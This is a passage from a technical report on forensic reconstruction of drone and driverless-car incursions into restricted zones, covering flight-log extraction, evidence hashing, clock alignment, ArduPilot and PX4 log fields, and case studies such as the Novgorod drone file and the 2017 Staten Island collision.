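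The DAT file was harder to extract than to read. The Phantom III's log card sits inside the body, and the researchers had to take the drone apart and cut away glue to remove it. They could instead switch the drone on and copy the files through its USB port, but every power-on creates a new DAT file. When they filled the card and switched the drone on for a few seconds, it deleted 12 of the oldest files and overwrote the space with zeros. An investigator who turns on a seized drone to see whether it works can therefore destroy the log of the flight under investigation. The drone also flew normally without the card, leaving no DAT file.

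### What the app's file leaves out

Investigators often have only the file from the phone app, because a phone is easier to obtain than a drone that has crashed in a lake. The file gives the route, battery level and flight mode, which is enough to answer many questions, but it is not very useful for a flight in which the drone ignored the pilot.

The app can record only what reaches the phone. If the radio link drops, the app stops recording or records outdated data, while the drone may fly on for minutes under its own failsafe. The aircraft's log covers that part of the flight.

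Even with a good link, the app receives only a summary of the flight data. If the pilot pushes the stick right and the drone flies left over a prison wall, the app's file may show both the stick position and the drone's track. To explain the difference, an investigator needs to know whether the drone received the command, what its compass and motion sensors were reading, and what the flight controller told the motors to do. If those details were recorded, they are in the aircraft's log.

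The phone or tablet holds evidence that the aircraft lacks. Clark and colleagues found a database on the tablet that contained no-fly zones, the user's email address and the last home point. In a case like the 2017 New York collision, where the app gave no warning of the restriction, such a database could help show which zones the app had stored.

Some manufacturers divide the records between drone and controller differently. The controller for Yuneec's Typhoon H has its own screen and Android computer. Salamh, Karabiyik and Rogers (2019), in *RPAS Forensic Validation Analysis Towards a Technical Investigation Process*, found the flight logs there as unencrypted spreadsheet files. From reference images of the drone's storage, they recovered the route, altitude, flight mode, voltage and error warnings of an 11-minute flight. The drone's videos contained no positions, so an investigator with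 only the camera card would have times and pictures but no coordinates.

### What commercial tools recover

Police laboratories mostly rely on commercial extraction software. Thornton and Bagheri Zadeh (2022), in *An investigation into Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) forensics*, tested two of these tools, Cellebrite UFED and Oxygen Forensic Detective, on four drones and the phones that controlled them. The tools could extract data from the DJI Phantom 4 and Mavic Pro. They did not support the DJI Mavic Mini or the Yuneec Mantis Q, so the researchers had only the memory cards and phones to examine for those drones. Removing the storage chips might have worked, but would probably have destroyed the drones.

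The Phantom 4 was second-hand and still held the previous owner's flight logs after a factory reset. An investigator therefore cannot assume that every log on a drone belongs to the person caught with it.

The evidence linking drones to their pilots was weak throughout. The drones held no data identifying the phones that had controlled them. The phones did hold data identifying the drones, but the detail varied by model. The iPhone used with the Phantom 4 stored the drone's serial number, while the one used with the Mavic Pro identified only the model. The phones also kept smaller copies of some photos, without most of their metadata. A copy on a DJI phone measured 1280 by 720 pixels, while the original on the drone's card measured 4000 by 3000, so the two files had different digital fingerprints although they showed the same scene.

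The recovered logs differed greatly in density. One 18-minute Phantom 4 flight had 54,644 entries, about 50 a second, with a position roughly every second. A four-minute Mavic Pro flight had 228 entries, and an earlier flight by the same drone had a position only every 15 seconds. In 15 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 225 metres and could cross the corner of a forbidden zone without a recorded position inside it. The Phantom III logged densely, so the gaps may come from the decoding software, and a second tool might fill them.

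Thornton and Bagheri Zadeh also describe how other researchers compared programs using a Phantom 4 and a larger DJI Matrice 210. Magnet AXIOM, a commercial product, could not decrypt the DAT files. The open-source program Autopsy decrypted them but gave wrong times for the first few entries. DatCon did best, though it had skipped a fifth of the records in the 2017 test. Investigators therefore have good reason to run at least two programs and compare their output.

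### Encryption of newer DJI logs

Outsiders could check DJI's records from the Phantom III without DJI's help because its encryption was weak, but such checks have become harder. According to Mandrenko's 2024 master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Analyzing Drone Flight Logs for Forensic Behaviour Reconstruction*, decryption keys and extraction methods exist for some models, such as the Phantom 4, but not for many newer ones. Mandrenko chose the Phantom 4 for the experiments partly for that reason, and much of the published research also covers older drones.

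DJI also now encrypts the app's files more strongly. To read files from recent versions, a program has to request a key from DJI's servers, so outsiders can read them only while DJI is willing to supply keys. Aircraft logs without a public key are even harder to read, because an investigator may have to ask DJI to decode them. In a dispute over whether DJI's software caused the flight, the company then controls the evidence about its own product.

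Even after a log is decrypted, the meaning of its values can be unclear. Mandrenko notes that DJI has published no official description of how its drones calculate or record the variables, so investigators depend on names that hobbyists have given them. The names also change between models. An earlier study of the Mavic 2 Zoom used a field for motor revolutions per minute, but the Phantom 4 log has no such field, so Mandrenko had to substitute one called "motor speed".

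An investigator with a readable log can sometimes work out facts that the drone never recorded directly. Mandrenko found that motor current rises linearly with the weight the drone carries, and used this to estimate the weight of dropped loads. The estimates for three 200-gram loads were 202, 233 and 236 grams. In a prison case, such an estimate could help show whether the drone carried a package over the wall.

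Mandrenko also tried to rebuild a drone's path without satellite positions, which could be useful if someone had jammed the signal. Mandrenko trained two neural networks on five flights over a sports field, then used them to predict the paths of three more flights there the same day. The predicted paths were close in shape to the real ones, but the error grew steadily with time. Mandrenko attributes this growth to wind and reduced the error by using the known start and end points.

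The test was easier than a real case, because the satellite receiver was working during the flights. Mandrenko removed the receiver's position fields but kept the flight controller's estimates of northward and eastward speed. Those estimates normally draw on satellite data, so some of the missing information probably remained in the input. Flights with the satellite signal blocked would be a better test.

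### Remote ID, radar and radio

If nobody recovers the drone or the phone, investigators have to rely on records from other sources. In December 2018, drone sightings at London's Gatwick airport disrupted about 1,000 flights over three days. Police never identified a pilot, so they had no flight log to examine.

US Remote ID rules require most drones that must be registered to broadcast a radio message about once a second. The message contains an identification number, the drone's position, altitude and speed, the time, and the position of the control station. Older drones can carry an add-on module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's current position. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the message, but only the FAA and the authorities it shares data with can connect the number to a registered owner.

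The drone does not have to store these messages, and no central archive collects them. The FAA's proposal in the Federal Register (2019) would also have required drones to send the information over the internet to service suppliers, but the final rule dropped that requirement. A Remote ID record therefore exists after the flight only if someone had a receiver running within range, as some airports, police forces and stadiums do.

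A drone normally calculates the position it broadcasts over Remote ID from its own satellite receiver, so the track is not an independent check on where the drone was. If false signals have misled the receiver, the broadcast repeats the error. Someone who builds a drone for smuggling can also leave out the transmitter.

Radar measures the drone's position without relying on the drone, so it can expose such an error. But air traffic radars are designed for much larger aircraft and may miss a small drone flying low, and dedicated drone-detection radars cover only certain sites. Radio receivers can instead detect signals between the drone and its controller. One receiver with a directional antenna gives a bearing, and bearings from two or more places cross at the transmitter. Recording the messages may add little because encryption can make them hard to read, as Kumar and Kothari point out.

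### What the law requires

In the United States, Part 107, the FAA's main rule for small commercial drones, requires no flight recorder or flight log. Manufacturers and software developers create the detailed logs described above to help them find faults. Pilots often keep copies. AirData (2026), a company that stores and analyses drone logs, has handled logs from more than 65 million flights and adds about a million flights a month. Its servers are another place to look when a pilot's phone is missing.

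Part 108, the FAA's planned rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, would add some record-keeping requirements. Its final text is not yet public. Congress set a deadline of December 7, 2026, but the White House's regulatory review office, which received the rule on July 10, still had it on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The FAA's August 2025 proposal would require operators to record the date, time, duration, purpose and flight path of every flight, along with the drone's registration number, the staff involved and the landing place, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. These records would help establish that a drone entered a forbidden zone, but an investigator would still need the sensor readings and setpoints to find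 out why.

Operators would also have to report certain events to the FAA. Mondaq's *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* lists unplanned landings, security breaches, data service failures and damage above $500. A drone that strayed into restricted airspace because of a map error and returned undamaged would fit none of these, unless a data service had failed.

The proposal would also change the command records. Staff would give the drone high-level instructions through an automated system and could not fly it by hand, a restriction drone operators objected to, according to DLA Piper (2025). The log would hold a few instructions such as "go to this address" instead of a continuous stream of stick positions, and the software would choose the route. An investigator would have to find out why it chose that route, much as with a driverless car.

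The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has flight-recorder requirements for large remotely piloted aircraft, but these do not cover the small drones behind most airport incursions. For both, only a second record at the control station can show what commands the pilot sent.

Research on flight recorders for smaller drones has gone further than the law. The *A55 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a university alliance that does drone research for the FAA, recommends a specific set of parameters for drone flight recorders and accepts SD cards as storage on smaller aircraft. It also recommends more research into whether recorders survive extreme conditions, which could destroy an ordinary memory card.

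## Preserving the records and putting them on one timeline

After an incident, investigators work in a fixed order so that nobody changes the records and a court can trust them. They isolate the vehicle, avoid powering it on, copy its storage, compute a digital fingerprint of the copy, write down every step and analyse only the copy. They then have to put records from different clocks on one timeline, because explaining why the vehicle entered a forbidden zone often depends on knowing whether a command came before or after the crossing.

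### From the scene to the copy

Isolating a vehicle means cutting it off from its networks. Investigators put a drone, its control station and the pilot's phone in bags that block radio signals, so that nobody can wipe the phone remotely. The operator of a driverless car could send it an update over its mobile data link, replacing the map or software the car was using when it entered the closed road. If the link is cut before the car has uploaded its logs, investigators have to copy them from the car itself.

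Leaving the power off protects the records already in storage, since a drone such as the Phantom III may delete old flight logs when it starts up. A car should be towed from the scene, because further impacts can overwrite an unlocked EDR record. If a machine is still running, cutting the power erases whatever its computers hold in volatile memory, so the investigator has to decide which loss matters more and note the reason.

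Investigators can read the data on some drones only while they are switched on. Thornton and Bagheri Zadeh describe the Parrot AR Drone, which has no port that reaches its internal storage, so earlier researchers had to power it up and connect over Wi-Fi. On another Parrot model, the Bebop, a cable gives access only to a media folder, and reaching the rest requires a remote login over the drone's wireless network. Anyone else could use the same login to edit the files. The drone may keep a history of typed commands, which would reveal the edits unless the editor altered the history too.

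The first principle of British police guidance is that investigators should not change data a court may rely on. Thornton and Bagheri Zadeh point out that a full examination of a phone or drone may be impossible without starting the device or loading software onto it. An examiner who must do this should document each change and, if possible, rehearse on another device. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes copies of drone storage for practice. VTO Labs, the contractor that made them, used three drones of each model. It read one intact, one through its circuit board and one from its removed chips.

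The copy should include the visible files and the empty space, where deleted logs may survive. Examiners normally connect the storage through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a disk but not alter it. They then compute a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length calculated from the whole contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different string. If the original and the copy have the same hash, the copy is exact, and examiners can recompute the hash a year later to check that nobody has changed the copy.

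Working only on the copy protects the original from the examiner's mistakes and software, and lets an opposing expert repeat the analysis from the same starting point. Stankovic, Mirza and Karabiyik, whose work Thornton and Bagheri Zadeh review, extracted the data on two workstations to catch errors caused by one computer's setup.

A hash cannot show, for example, whether the drone in the laboratory is the one from the airfield. Investigators show this with the chain of custody, a written record of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Police seal the evidence in bags, and each holder enters the date and time on a continuity form. If the record has a gap, the defence can argue that somebody swapped or edited the item, and a court may exclude it.

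### Hash chains

A hash computed in a laboratory protects a log only from that moment. Before then, the log was in the hands of a pilot, an operator or a manufacturer with an interest in its contents. A recorder can protect the earlier period by hashing each record as it writes it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it.

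A toy hash function starts from a hash of 1. For each new record, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose a drone logs how many metres it is inside a forbidden zone, and the first three records are 0, 12 and 27. Somebody later changes the 12 to 0.

| Record | Original value | Original hash | Edited value | Hash recalculated after the edit |
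|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 61 | 0 | 49 |
| 3 | 27 | 66 | 27 | 79 |

If the editor does not change the stored hashes, the check fails at record 2, where the file contains 61 but the calculation gives 49. If the editor replaces that 61 with 49, the check fails at record 3. Replacing the 66 with 79 as well makes the file consistent again, and then only a copy of the original 66 held by somebody else will expose the change. Deleting the third record leaves a valid, shorter chain. The recorder therefore needs to send its latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, or sign it with a key stored in a chip where the operator cannot read it.

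Altered records can easily pass the toy function's check. Changing the third record from 27 to 14 as well brings the final hash back to 66. Nobody has published a practical way to alter records and keep the same final hash with SHA-256.

An intact hash chain does not prove that a record was true when the machine wrote it. If false satellite signals cause a drone to calculate a position outside the zone, the recorder will still hash that wrong position securely. The same is true if a car's software classified a closed ramp as open. Anyone can also invent a flight and build a valid chain over it in less than a second, so the deposit with an outsider has to date from the time of the flight.

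### Four kinds of time

Records from one incident rarely share a clock.

| Clock | What it counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boot time | Time since the computer started | It has no date, and returns to zero if the computer restarts |
| GPS time | Time since January 6, 1980, without leap seconds | It runs 18 seconds ahead of UTC |
| UTC | The world's reference for civil time | A receiver that has just started may apply an outdated leap-second count |
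| Phone time | Usually UTC from the mobile network, shown in local time | The user can change it, and the time zone may be missing from the file |

Timekeepers occasionally add a leap second to UTC to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. They have added 18 since GPS time began, most recently at the end of 2016.

UTC is the natural choice for the common timeline. To convert times since boot, the investigator looks for an entry that records both clocks. For example, if the flight controller received a satellite time of 14:05:28 GPS time when it had been running for 512.4 seconds, the UTC time was 14:05:10, because GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of UTC. The controller therefore started at 13:56:37.6 UTC, and adding that starting time to every other entry converts it to UTC. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by perhaps 20 parts per million, so the error is only 24 milliseconds in a 20-minute flight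 but almost 9 seconds on a tablet that has been offline for five days.

Entries in the same log can also be hard to pair because they are recorded at different rates. *Data Comets* (Saffo, Leventidis and colleagues, 2020), which describes a tool for plotting PX4 logs, reports more than 3,000 possible attributes, recorded at rates from a few times a flight to several hundred times a second. An analyst may have to compare a motor output with a temperature reading from a minute earlier, and should mark the age of the older reading when plotting the two side by side.

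Time zones cause larger errors. Salamh and colleagues give the start of their Typhoon H flight as 13:51:06.950, with an offset from UTC printed as "−00:06". They presumably meant six hours, but the printed offset is six minutes, which is more than half the length of the flight.

### An 18-second error

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second straight towards the boundary of a forbidden zone. Its position track, stamped in GPS time, shows it crossing at 14:05:20. The control station's log, kept in UTC, shows that the pilot pressed the return-home button at 14:05:10.

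If the investigator treats both clocks as UTC, the command comes 10 seconds before the crossing, when the drone was still 150 metres outside. The automated flight home then appears to have taken the drone into the zone.

But 14:05:20 GPS time is 14:05:02 UTC. The drone crossed the boundary 8 seconds before the pilot pressed the button, and by then it was 120 metres inside. The uncorrected timeline reverses the order of these two events and puts the drone 270 metres from its true position (18 seconds at 15 metres per second). On the corrected timeline, return-home cannot have caused the entry, and the pilot may have pressed the button because of a warning on the screen.

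An event recorded in both logs would expose the mistake. If the flight controller's log had survived, it would show the switch to return mode at about 14:05:28 GPS time, apparently 18 seconds after the button press. That is far too long for a radio delay, but it matches the offset between GPS time and UTC.

### Matching events

Matching events also works when one record has no usable clock. A car's EDR stores no date or time, but the impact that marks its time zero should also appear as a spike in the operator's timestamped acceleration log. Lining up the two gives the EDR's pre-crash readings a time of day. On a drone, investigators can match the moments when the motors are armed, the drone takes off and it hits the ground. Matching two events far apart in time is better than matching one, because it reveals clock drift as well as the offset.

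Timestamps for the same event on two devices never match perfectly, because a signal takes time to travel between them. Thornton and Bagheri Zadeh cite a study of a DJI Spark in which the same videos had slightly different timestamps on the drone's card and on the phone. The researchers traced the difference to the delay in sending the video over the network. Salamh and colleagues recommend comparing the times in media files with the flight log to check for tampering. An examiner who does this has to allow for such delays before calling a mismatch suspicious.

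Investigators can use a message and its reply to estimate the offset between two clocks and limit the error in that estimate. Suppose a driverless car asks remote assistance for help at 100.00 seconds on its own clock, and the assistance centre logs the request at 103.20 on its clock. The centre replies at 109.20, and the car receives the answer at 106.30. The centre's clock appears to be ahead by 3.20 seconds on the way out and 2.90 on the way back, so the best estimate is the average, 3.05 seconds. The exchange took 6.30 seconds by the car's clock, and the centre took 6.00 seconds to reply, so the messages spent 0.30 seconds in transit. The estimate can be wrong by at most half of that, or 0.15 seconds, even if one direction was much slower than the other.

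### How certain is the crossing time?

A crossing time needs an error bound, and three errors usually add up to it. The vehicle crosses somewhere between its last recorded position outside the zone and its first one inside. The positions themselves are inexact, and so is the conversion to UTC. If the investigator takes the midpoint between the two samples as the crossing time, the largest error is

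Δ*t* = *s*/2 + *e*/*v* + *c*

where *s* is the time between samples, *e* the position error, *v* the speed at right angles to the boundary and *c* the clock error.

If the drone in the example logs one sample a second, with a position error of 6 metres and a clock error of 0.1 seconds, the bound is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1 second, so the crossing happened between 14:05:01 and 14:05:03 UTC. The control station logs whole seconds, so a button press logged at 14:05:10 could have come as late as 14:05:11. If the station's clock was within 2 seconds of UTC, the press came between 14:05:08 and 14:05:13. The two ranges are 5 seconds apart, so the crossing came first. If the station's clock could have been more than 7 seconds fast, the ranges would overlap and the investigator could not tell which came first.

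The bound also depends on the angle of crossing. A drone that crosses the boundary at 10 degrees approaches it at only 2.6 metres per second, which increases the bound to almost 3 seconds.

The same sum applies to a car. Suppose it logs its position 10 times a second, to within 1.5 metres, as it drives past the cones at 30 metres per second. With the 0.15-second clock error from the remote assistance exchange, the timing error is at most 0.25 seconds, or 7.5 metres of road. That is usually precise enough to tell whether an assistant's approval reached the car before it entered the closure.

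### The route file from Novgorod

In late 2025 and early 2026, a public dispute between Russia and Ukraine came to depend on a decoded drone file. On December 29, 2025, Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 long-range drones overnight against a residence of President Vladimir Putin near Valdai, in the Novgorod region. Ukraine denied it, and its Foreign Intelligence Service's *The kremlin’s Statements About an Attack on putin’s Residence Are Fake* (2025) called the accusation an information operation to disrupt agreements between the Ukrainian and US presidents. The next day, the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia would provide no evidence, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to share evidence of alleged Ukrainian drone strike* (2025).

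Two days later, Russia offered evidence. Kyiv Post's *Moscow Vows to Provide Evidence After US Rejects Claim* quotes the defence ministry's statement that specialists had extracted a "flight mission file" from one drone's navigation unit, and that the route ended at the residence. The same day, January 1, Admiral Igor Kostyukov, the head of Russian military intelligence, handed a US military attaché what he described as the drone's controlling mechanism. Free Malaysia Today's *Russia hands US ‘proof’ of Ukrainian strike attempt on Putin’s residence* (2026), which carried the Reuters account, quotes him as saying the decoded memory confirmed the target "without question". UNN's *Russia handed over to the US data from a drone* reports that the materials included routing data Russia had already decrypted.

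By then, US intelligence had reached the opposite conclusion. CIA director John Ratcliffe told President Trump on December 31 that Ukraine had not been targeting the residence, as CNN reported in CP24's *CIA assesses Ukraine was not targeting a Putin residence in drone attack* (2026). The Jerusalem Post cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine had been trying to hit a military target in the same region. Trump had at first said he was "very angry" about the alleged attack, but on January 4 he told reporters that US officials had checked and did not believe it had happened, although "something happened nearby" (Superville and Madhani, 2026, *‘Something happened nearby’*, Associated Press).

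Both accounts could be consistent with a genuine controller. If Ukraine was attacking a military site in the Novgorod region, Russia could easily have recovered a real drone with its route still in memory. The two sides would then disagree only about the coordinates of the last waypoint, which take up a few bytes. Russian specialists decoded the controller before any outsider saw it. They could have changed those bytes, and a hash computed afterwards would have matched the altered file.

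In Ukrinform's *Drone debris shown by Russia cannot serve as proof*, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation objects that nobody knows where the photographed debris came from, or when and where it appeared. The Center is a state body and hardly neutral, but its objection about custody is sound. To answer it, Russia would have needed records from the moment of recovery, such as footage of the wreck where it fell, or a hash deposited with a third party before the decoding. Russia's defence ministry released a video of a downed drone in a snowy forest, but The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Reveals More Details of Alleged Drone Attack on Putin’s Residence* (2025) notes that nothing in the video let outsiders verify the time or place.

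Even if the file is authentic, it describes only one of the 91 drones. The ministry said it had shot down 50 of them over the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, and on its map those interceptions were centred about 520 kilometres south of Valdai. It did not explain how it knew where those drones were going. Its count for the Novgorod region had also risen from 18 drones to 41.

The handover did let US specialists decode the memory themselves, look for traces of rewriting, and compare the stored route with radar or satellite observations of the flight. A forger would have to make the earlier waypoints fit a track that others may have seen. The last waypoint is harder to check if the drone fell before its final turn, because it never flew the part of the route that would confirm its target. Similar doubts arise when a robotaxi company decodes its own logs, although outsiders can often check them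 against traffic camera footage of the whole entry.

The CIA's assessment is also open to doubt, because the agency did not publish its evidence and Washington was mediating the peace talks. But the burden of proof was on Russia, which made the accusation, and its file shows at most that Russia had a controller containing those coordinates on the day it handed the unit over. Neither side's public position has changed much since. Putin repeated the accusation in June 2026, according to RT's *Путин заявил, что ВСУ знали о его отсутствии в резиденции* (2026). In August a Russian deputy foreign minister still called Kyiv's complicity "obvious", and Lenta.ru's *Украину обвинили в попытке уйти от ответственности за атаку на резиденцию Путина* (2026) cited the same decoded file to support the charge.

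## Commands from the operator and from the machine's own automation

Once the records are on one timeline, an investigator can trace backwards from the movement that carried the vehicle over the boundary. A drone's motors respond to a setpoint, which depends on the flight mode. The mode determines how much of the flying the software does, and either a person or an automatic function selected it. The trace therefore ends at a stick, a button, a stored plan or a failsafe. In a driverless car, the trace runs from the steering to the path the planner chose, then to the map, the detected objects or an answer from remote assistance.

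### The fields to follow

ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages* describes each record that ArduPilot can write. RCOU holds the outputs to the motors. ATT holds the tilt and heading that the controller demanded and those that the drone achieved, and PSCN and PSCE do the same for its position to the north and east. Comparing the demanded and achieved values shows whether the drone followed its setpoints or drifted.

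The MODE record gives a reason code, from 0 to 55, for each mode change. Code 1 means the change came from the pilot's transmitter, and code 2 means it came from a ground station command. Code 3 means a lost radio link, code 4 a low battery and code 10 a fence breach.

The next step depends on the flight mode. In Loiter mode, the drone holds its position until the pilot moves a stick, so the relevant record is the stick input. In Auto mode, it flies a stored mission, and the log lists the uploaded mission and each item as the drone starts it. In Guided mode, it receives targets by radio during the flight.

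PX4 stores similar information under different names:

| What the investigator looks for | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Active flight mode | MODE, field Mode | nav_state |
| Reason for the mode | MODE, field Rsn | nav_state compared with nav_state_user_intention, and the failsafe flag |
| Stick positions | RCIN | roll, pitch, yaw, throttle |
| Where the stick positions came from | RCI2, field OMask | data_source |
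| Sender of a command | MAVC, fields SS and SC | source_system, source_component, from_external |

The status record in PX4's *VehicleStatus (UORB message)* stores the mode the user selected and the active mode, but it has no list of reasons for a mode change. If the user selected position control and the active mode is return, a failsafe probably made the change. A separate flag shows whether the user took back control during a failsafe. If that flag was set before the drone crossed the boundary, the pilot was probably flying it.

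Stick positions can reach a drone from the ordinary transmitter or from a ground station over MAVLink, the message format that ground stations and drones commonly share. The data source field in PX4's *ManualControlSetpoint (UORB message)* shows which one was used. By default, PX4 keeps using the first valid source it finds until the drone restarts, according to PX4's *manual control*, so a change of source in mid-flight needs explaining. ArduPilot, by contrast, falls back to the ordinary transmitter within a few seconds if stick input over MAVLink stops, according to ArduPilot's *RC Input (aka Pilot Input)*.

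For single commands such as "return to launch", PX4's *VehicleCommand (UORB message)* lists the sending system's number and whether the command came from outside the flight controller. The sender fills in its own number, so a match with the pilot's ground station does not rule out an attacker who copied that number.

### An invented log, read backwards

Suppose a block of closed airspace lies between 200 and 400 metres north of a quadcopter's take-off point. The pilot has flown around it and is hovering 600 metres north, at a height of 40 metres. The drone then crosses the block's northern edge. The entries below are simplified from its ArduPilot log, with times in seconds since power-on and positions in metres north of the take-off point.

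```
1   341.6   MODE   Mode 5, Rsn 1
2   412.0   RCIN   C1 1500, C2 1500, C3 1500, C4 1500
3   415.2   RCI2   Flags 2
4   415.2   ERR    Subsys 5, ECode 1
5   415.2   MODE   Mode 6, Rsn 3
6   437.2   PSCN   TPN 400, PN 401
7   437.2   ATT    DesPitch -8, Pitch -8, Yaw 180
8   437.2   RCOU   C1 1541, C2 1537, C3 1544, C4 1539
```

Line 8 shows the controller's outputs to the four motors at the moment of the crossing, as pulse lengths in microseconds from about 1,000 (stopped) to 2,000 (full power). They are almost equal, so the controller was not compensating for a weak motor. In line 7, the controller demanded a tilt of 8 degrees nose-down, and the drone achieved it, facing due south. In line 6, the target position was 400 metres north and the actual position was 401. The drone was following its target into the zone to within a metre, so it had not drifted there.

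The setpoint follows from line 5, where mode 6 is return to launch and reason 3 is the loss of the radio link. Line 4 is the matching error from the radio failsafe. In line 3, the flag for valid stick input is off and the failsafe flag is on. Line 2, about three seconds earlier, shows all four stick channels centred. Line 1 shows that the pilot had selected Loiter from the transmitter more than a minute before.

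The drone was therefore hovering without a stick command when the link dropped, and 22 seconds later its failsafe had flown it into the closed block. The log does not show why the link dropped. The transmitter's battery may have run out, somebody may have jammed the signal, or the pilot may have switched the transmitter off.

Mode numbers depend on the type of aircraft. MathWorks' *Flight Mode Mapping* lists number 6 on a fixed-wing plane as a fly-by-wire mode, in which the pilot steers. An examiner who used that table for a quadcopter would misread line 5 as the pilot taking control at the moment the pilot lost it.

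Gaps in the log can also mislead an investigator. According to ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner*, a pilot can pause the continuous records from a switch on the transmitter. Lines 2, 6, 7 and 8 would then be missing, but ArduPilot would keep logging events and mode changes, so the reason for the return flight would still be recorded. A separate counter shows how many entries the logger dropped because it could not keep up.

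### Automation that works as designed

No part of the hypothetical drone was broken. According to ArduPilot's *RTL mode*, a copter first climbs to a set altitude, 15 metres by default, and then flies to the home position, or to a closer rally point (an alternative landing place) if the operator has stored one. By default it flies in a straight line, even if that line crosses a fence.

ArduPilot's *Object Avoidance with Dijkstra’s* describes a setting that makes the software work out a list of safe areas from the stored fences and stay-out zones, then find the shortest route through them. The setting works in Auto, Guided and return modes. The owner has to switch it on, and it can avoid only zones that somebody has loaded.

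The log lists the drone's settings and the fence points stored on board, which helps investigators distinguish between causes that would produce the same path on a map. If the closed block is missing from the fence points, the drone had no data about it. If the block was stored but route planning was off, the software flew the straight line set by its configuration. If the block was stored and route planning was on, the investigator should look for a fault or a false position.

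Two otherwise identical drones with the same fence could also fly home by different routes if they run different software versions. According to PX4, a drone running version 1.17 of its software returns by a direct path. PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, which covers the newer development version, describes a preference for a path that takes account of the geofence where possible.

The investigator should also check where "home" was. It is normally the take-off point, but a command can move it during the flight. ArduPilot logs an event when the home position is set, and it logs the MAVLink commands it receives with the sender's number.

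A mission can contain an error before take-off. Suppose a planner wants to send a drone to latitude 40.6127 but types 40.6217. The difference of 0.009 degrees moves the waypoint a kilometre north. The drone will fly there accurately, so its desired and actual positions will agree. To find the mistake, an investigator has to compare the mission with something outside the drone, such as the customer's order. The investigator can also check the copy on the control station to learn when the error arose. If the copy has 40.6217, the error was there before the upload, and if it has 40.6127, something changed the number on the way to the drone.

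Heights cause a similar problem, because each waypoint has a setting that measures its height from either sea level or the home position. If the planner enters 220 metres, meaning above sea level, but the setting measures from a take-off point 150 metres above sea level, the drone flies at 370 metres above sea level and could enter a zone that begins at 300.

### A database with the restriction missing

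Many pilots never load a fence and rely on the zones in the manufacturer's app. In 2017, DJI's system, Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), sorted zones into four categories and usually put temporary flight restrictions (TFRs) in the "authorization" category. The app limited flight in these zones by default, but a user with permission could unlock one through a verified DJI account. An unlock is useful to an investigator because whoever unlocked the zone must have known it was there.

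In August 2017, DJI switched off the TFR part of GEO because of a fault in this unlocking step. According to the NTSB, DJI decided that losing the warnings was better than obstructing people helping with firefighting and disaster recovery, since GEO was only advisory. That was a reasonable choice, but DJI did not notify customers, who could no longer tell whether an area had no restrictions or GEO had no data on them. DJI restored the function in October.

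#### The New York collision

The function was still off on September 21, when the Phantom 4 hit the Army helicopter off Staten Island. The NTSB never had the drone's onboard log, because only a motor and part of an arm were recovered. Instead, it compared the log from the pilot's tablet with air traffic radar and the helicopter's data. The public docket also contains the pilot's interview, according to AOPA's *Drone far beyond sight during Black Hawk collision*.

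| Local time | Drone | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 19:11:34 | Takes off from the Brooklyn shore | |
| 19:14:30 | About 1.5 miles from the pilot | Pass about a mile from the pilot, in the same line of sight |
| 19:15:30 | Stops north-east of Hoffman Island for about two minutes | Fly east along the Coney Island shore |
| 19:19:15 | Pilot presses return-home; the drone turns north-east | Have turned back towards their base and are just west of Coney Island |
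| 19:19:51 | Battery warning | |
| 19:20:17.6 | Log ends | Position and altitude match the drone's last entry |

The battery warning in the table came 36 seconds after the pilot pressed return-home, so it cannot have prompted him. The return flight did not take the drone into a forbidden zone, because the drone was already inside both of them. The restriction for the United Nations General Assembly covered the take-off point. The second restriction, for the president's visit, covered everything within 30 nautical miles of Bedminster, New Jersey. The take-off point was 30.35 nautical miles from the centre of that zone and Hoffman Island was 29.22, so the drone crossed the boundary about a third of the way to the island. By 19:14:30, almost five minutes before the pilot pressed the button, it was well past that point.

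About nine seconds of telemetry are missing from the return flight, a gap the NTSB attributed to the drone being near the limit of its remote controller's range. The data resumed just before the collision, and the pilot agreed that the log was accurate. To match the altitudes, the investigators had to adjust for the drone measuring height from its take-off point, about 7 feet above sea level, while the helicopter's altitude was measured from sea level.

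The pilot told investigators that he did not know about TFRs, had wanted to fly "over the ocean", and had neither seen nor heard the helicopters. When the signal disappeared, he waited about 30 minutes for the drone, then assumed it had malfunctioned and crashed in the water. He learned of the collision only when the NTSB contacted him.

The NTSB could check parts of this account against the flight data. The pilot said he knew that drones should stay below 400 feet, but an earlier flight that evening had gone above 547 feet, 1.8 miles away. He had made 38 flights in the previous 30 days, so inexperience with the controls does not explain the flight. His claim that the app gave no warning is easier to believe, since the function was disabled and the tablet was offline. The evidence that he did not know about the restrictions is mainly his own statement. The lack of a warning supports it, but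 he could have heard about the United Nations meeting on the news.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Driverless cars' behavior around school buses has involved a similar mix of software and human decisions. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus that has stopped for children and is showing its stop signals, so the road beside it becomes a forbidden zone for a minute or so. Waymo's cars broke this rule in Austin more than once, and the records point to at least two causes.

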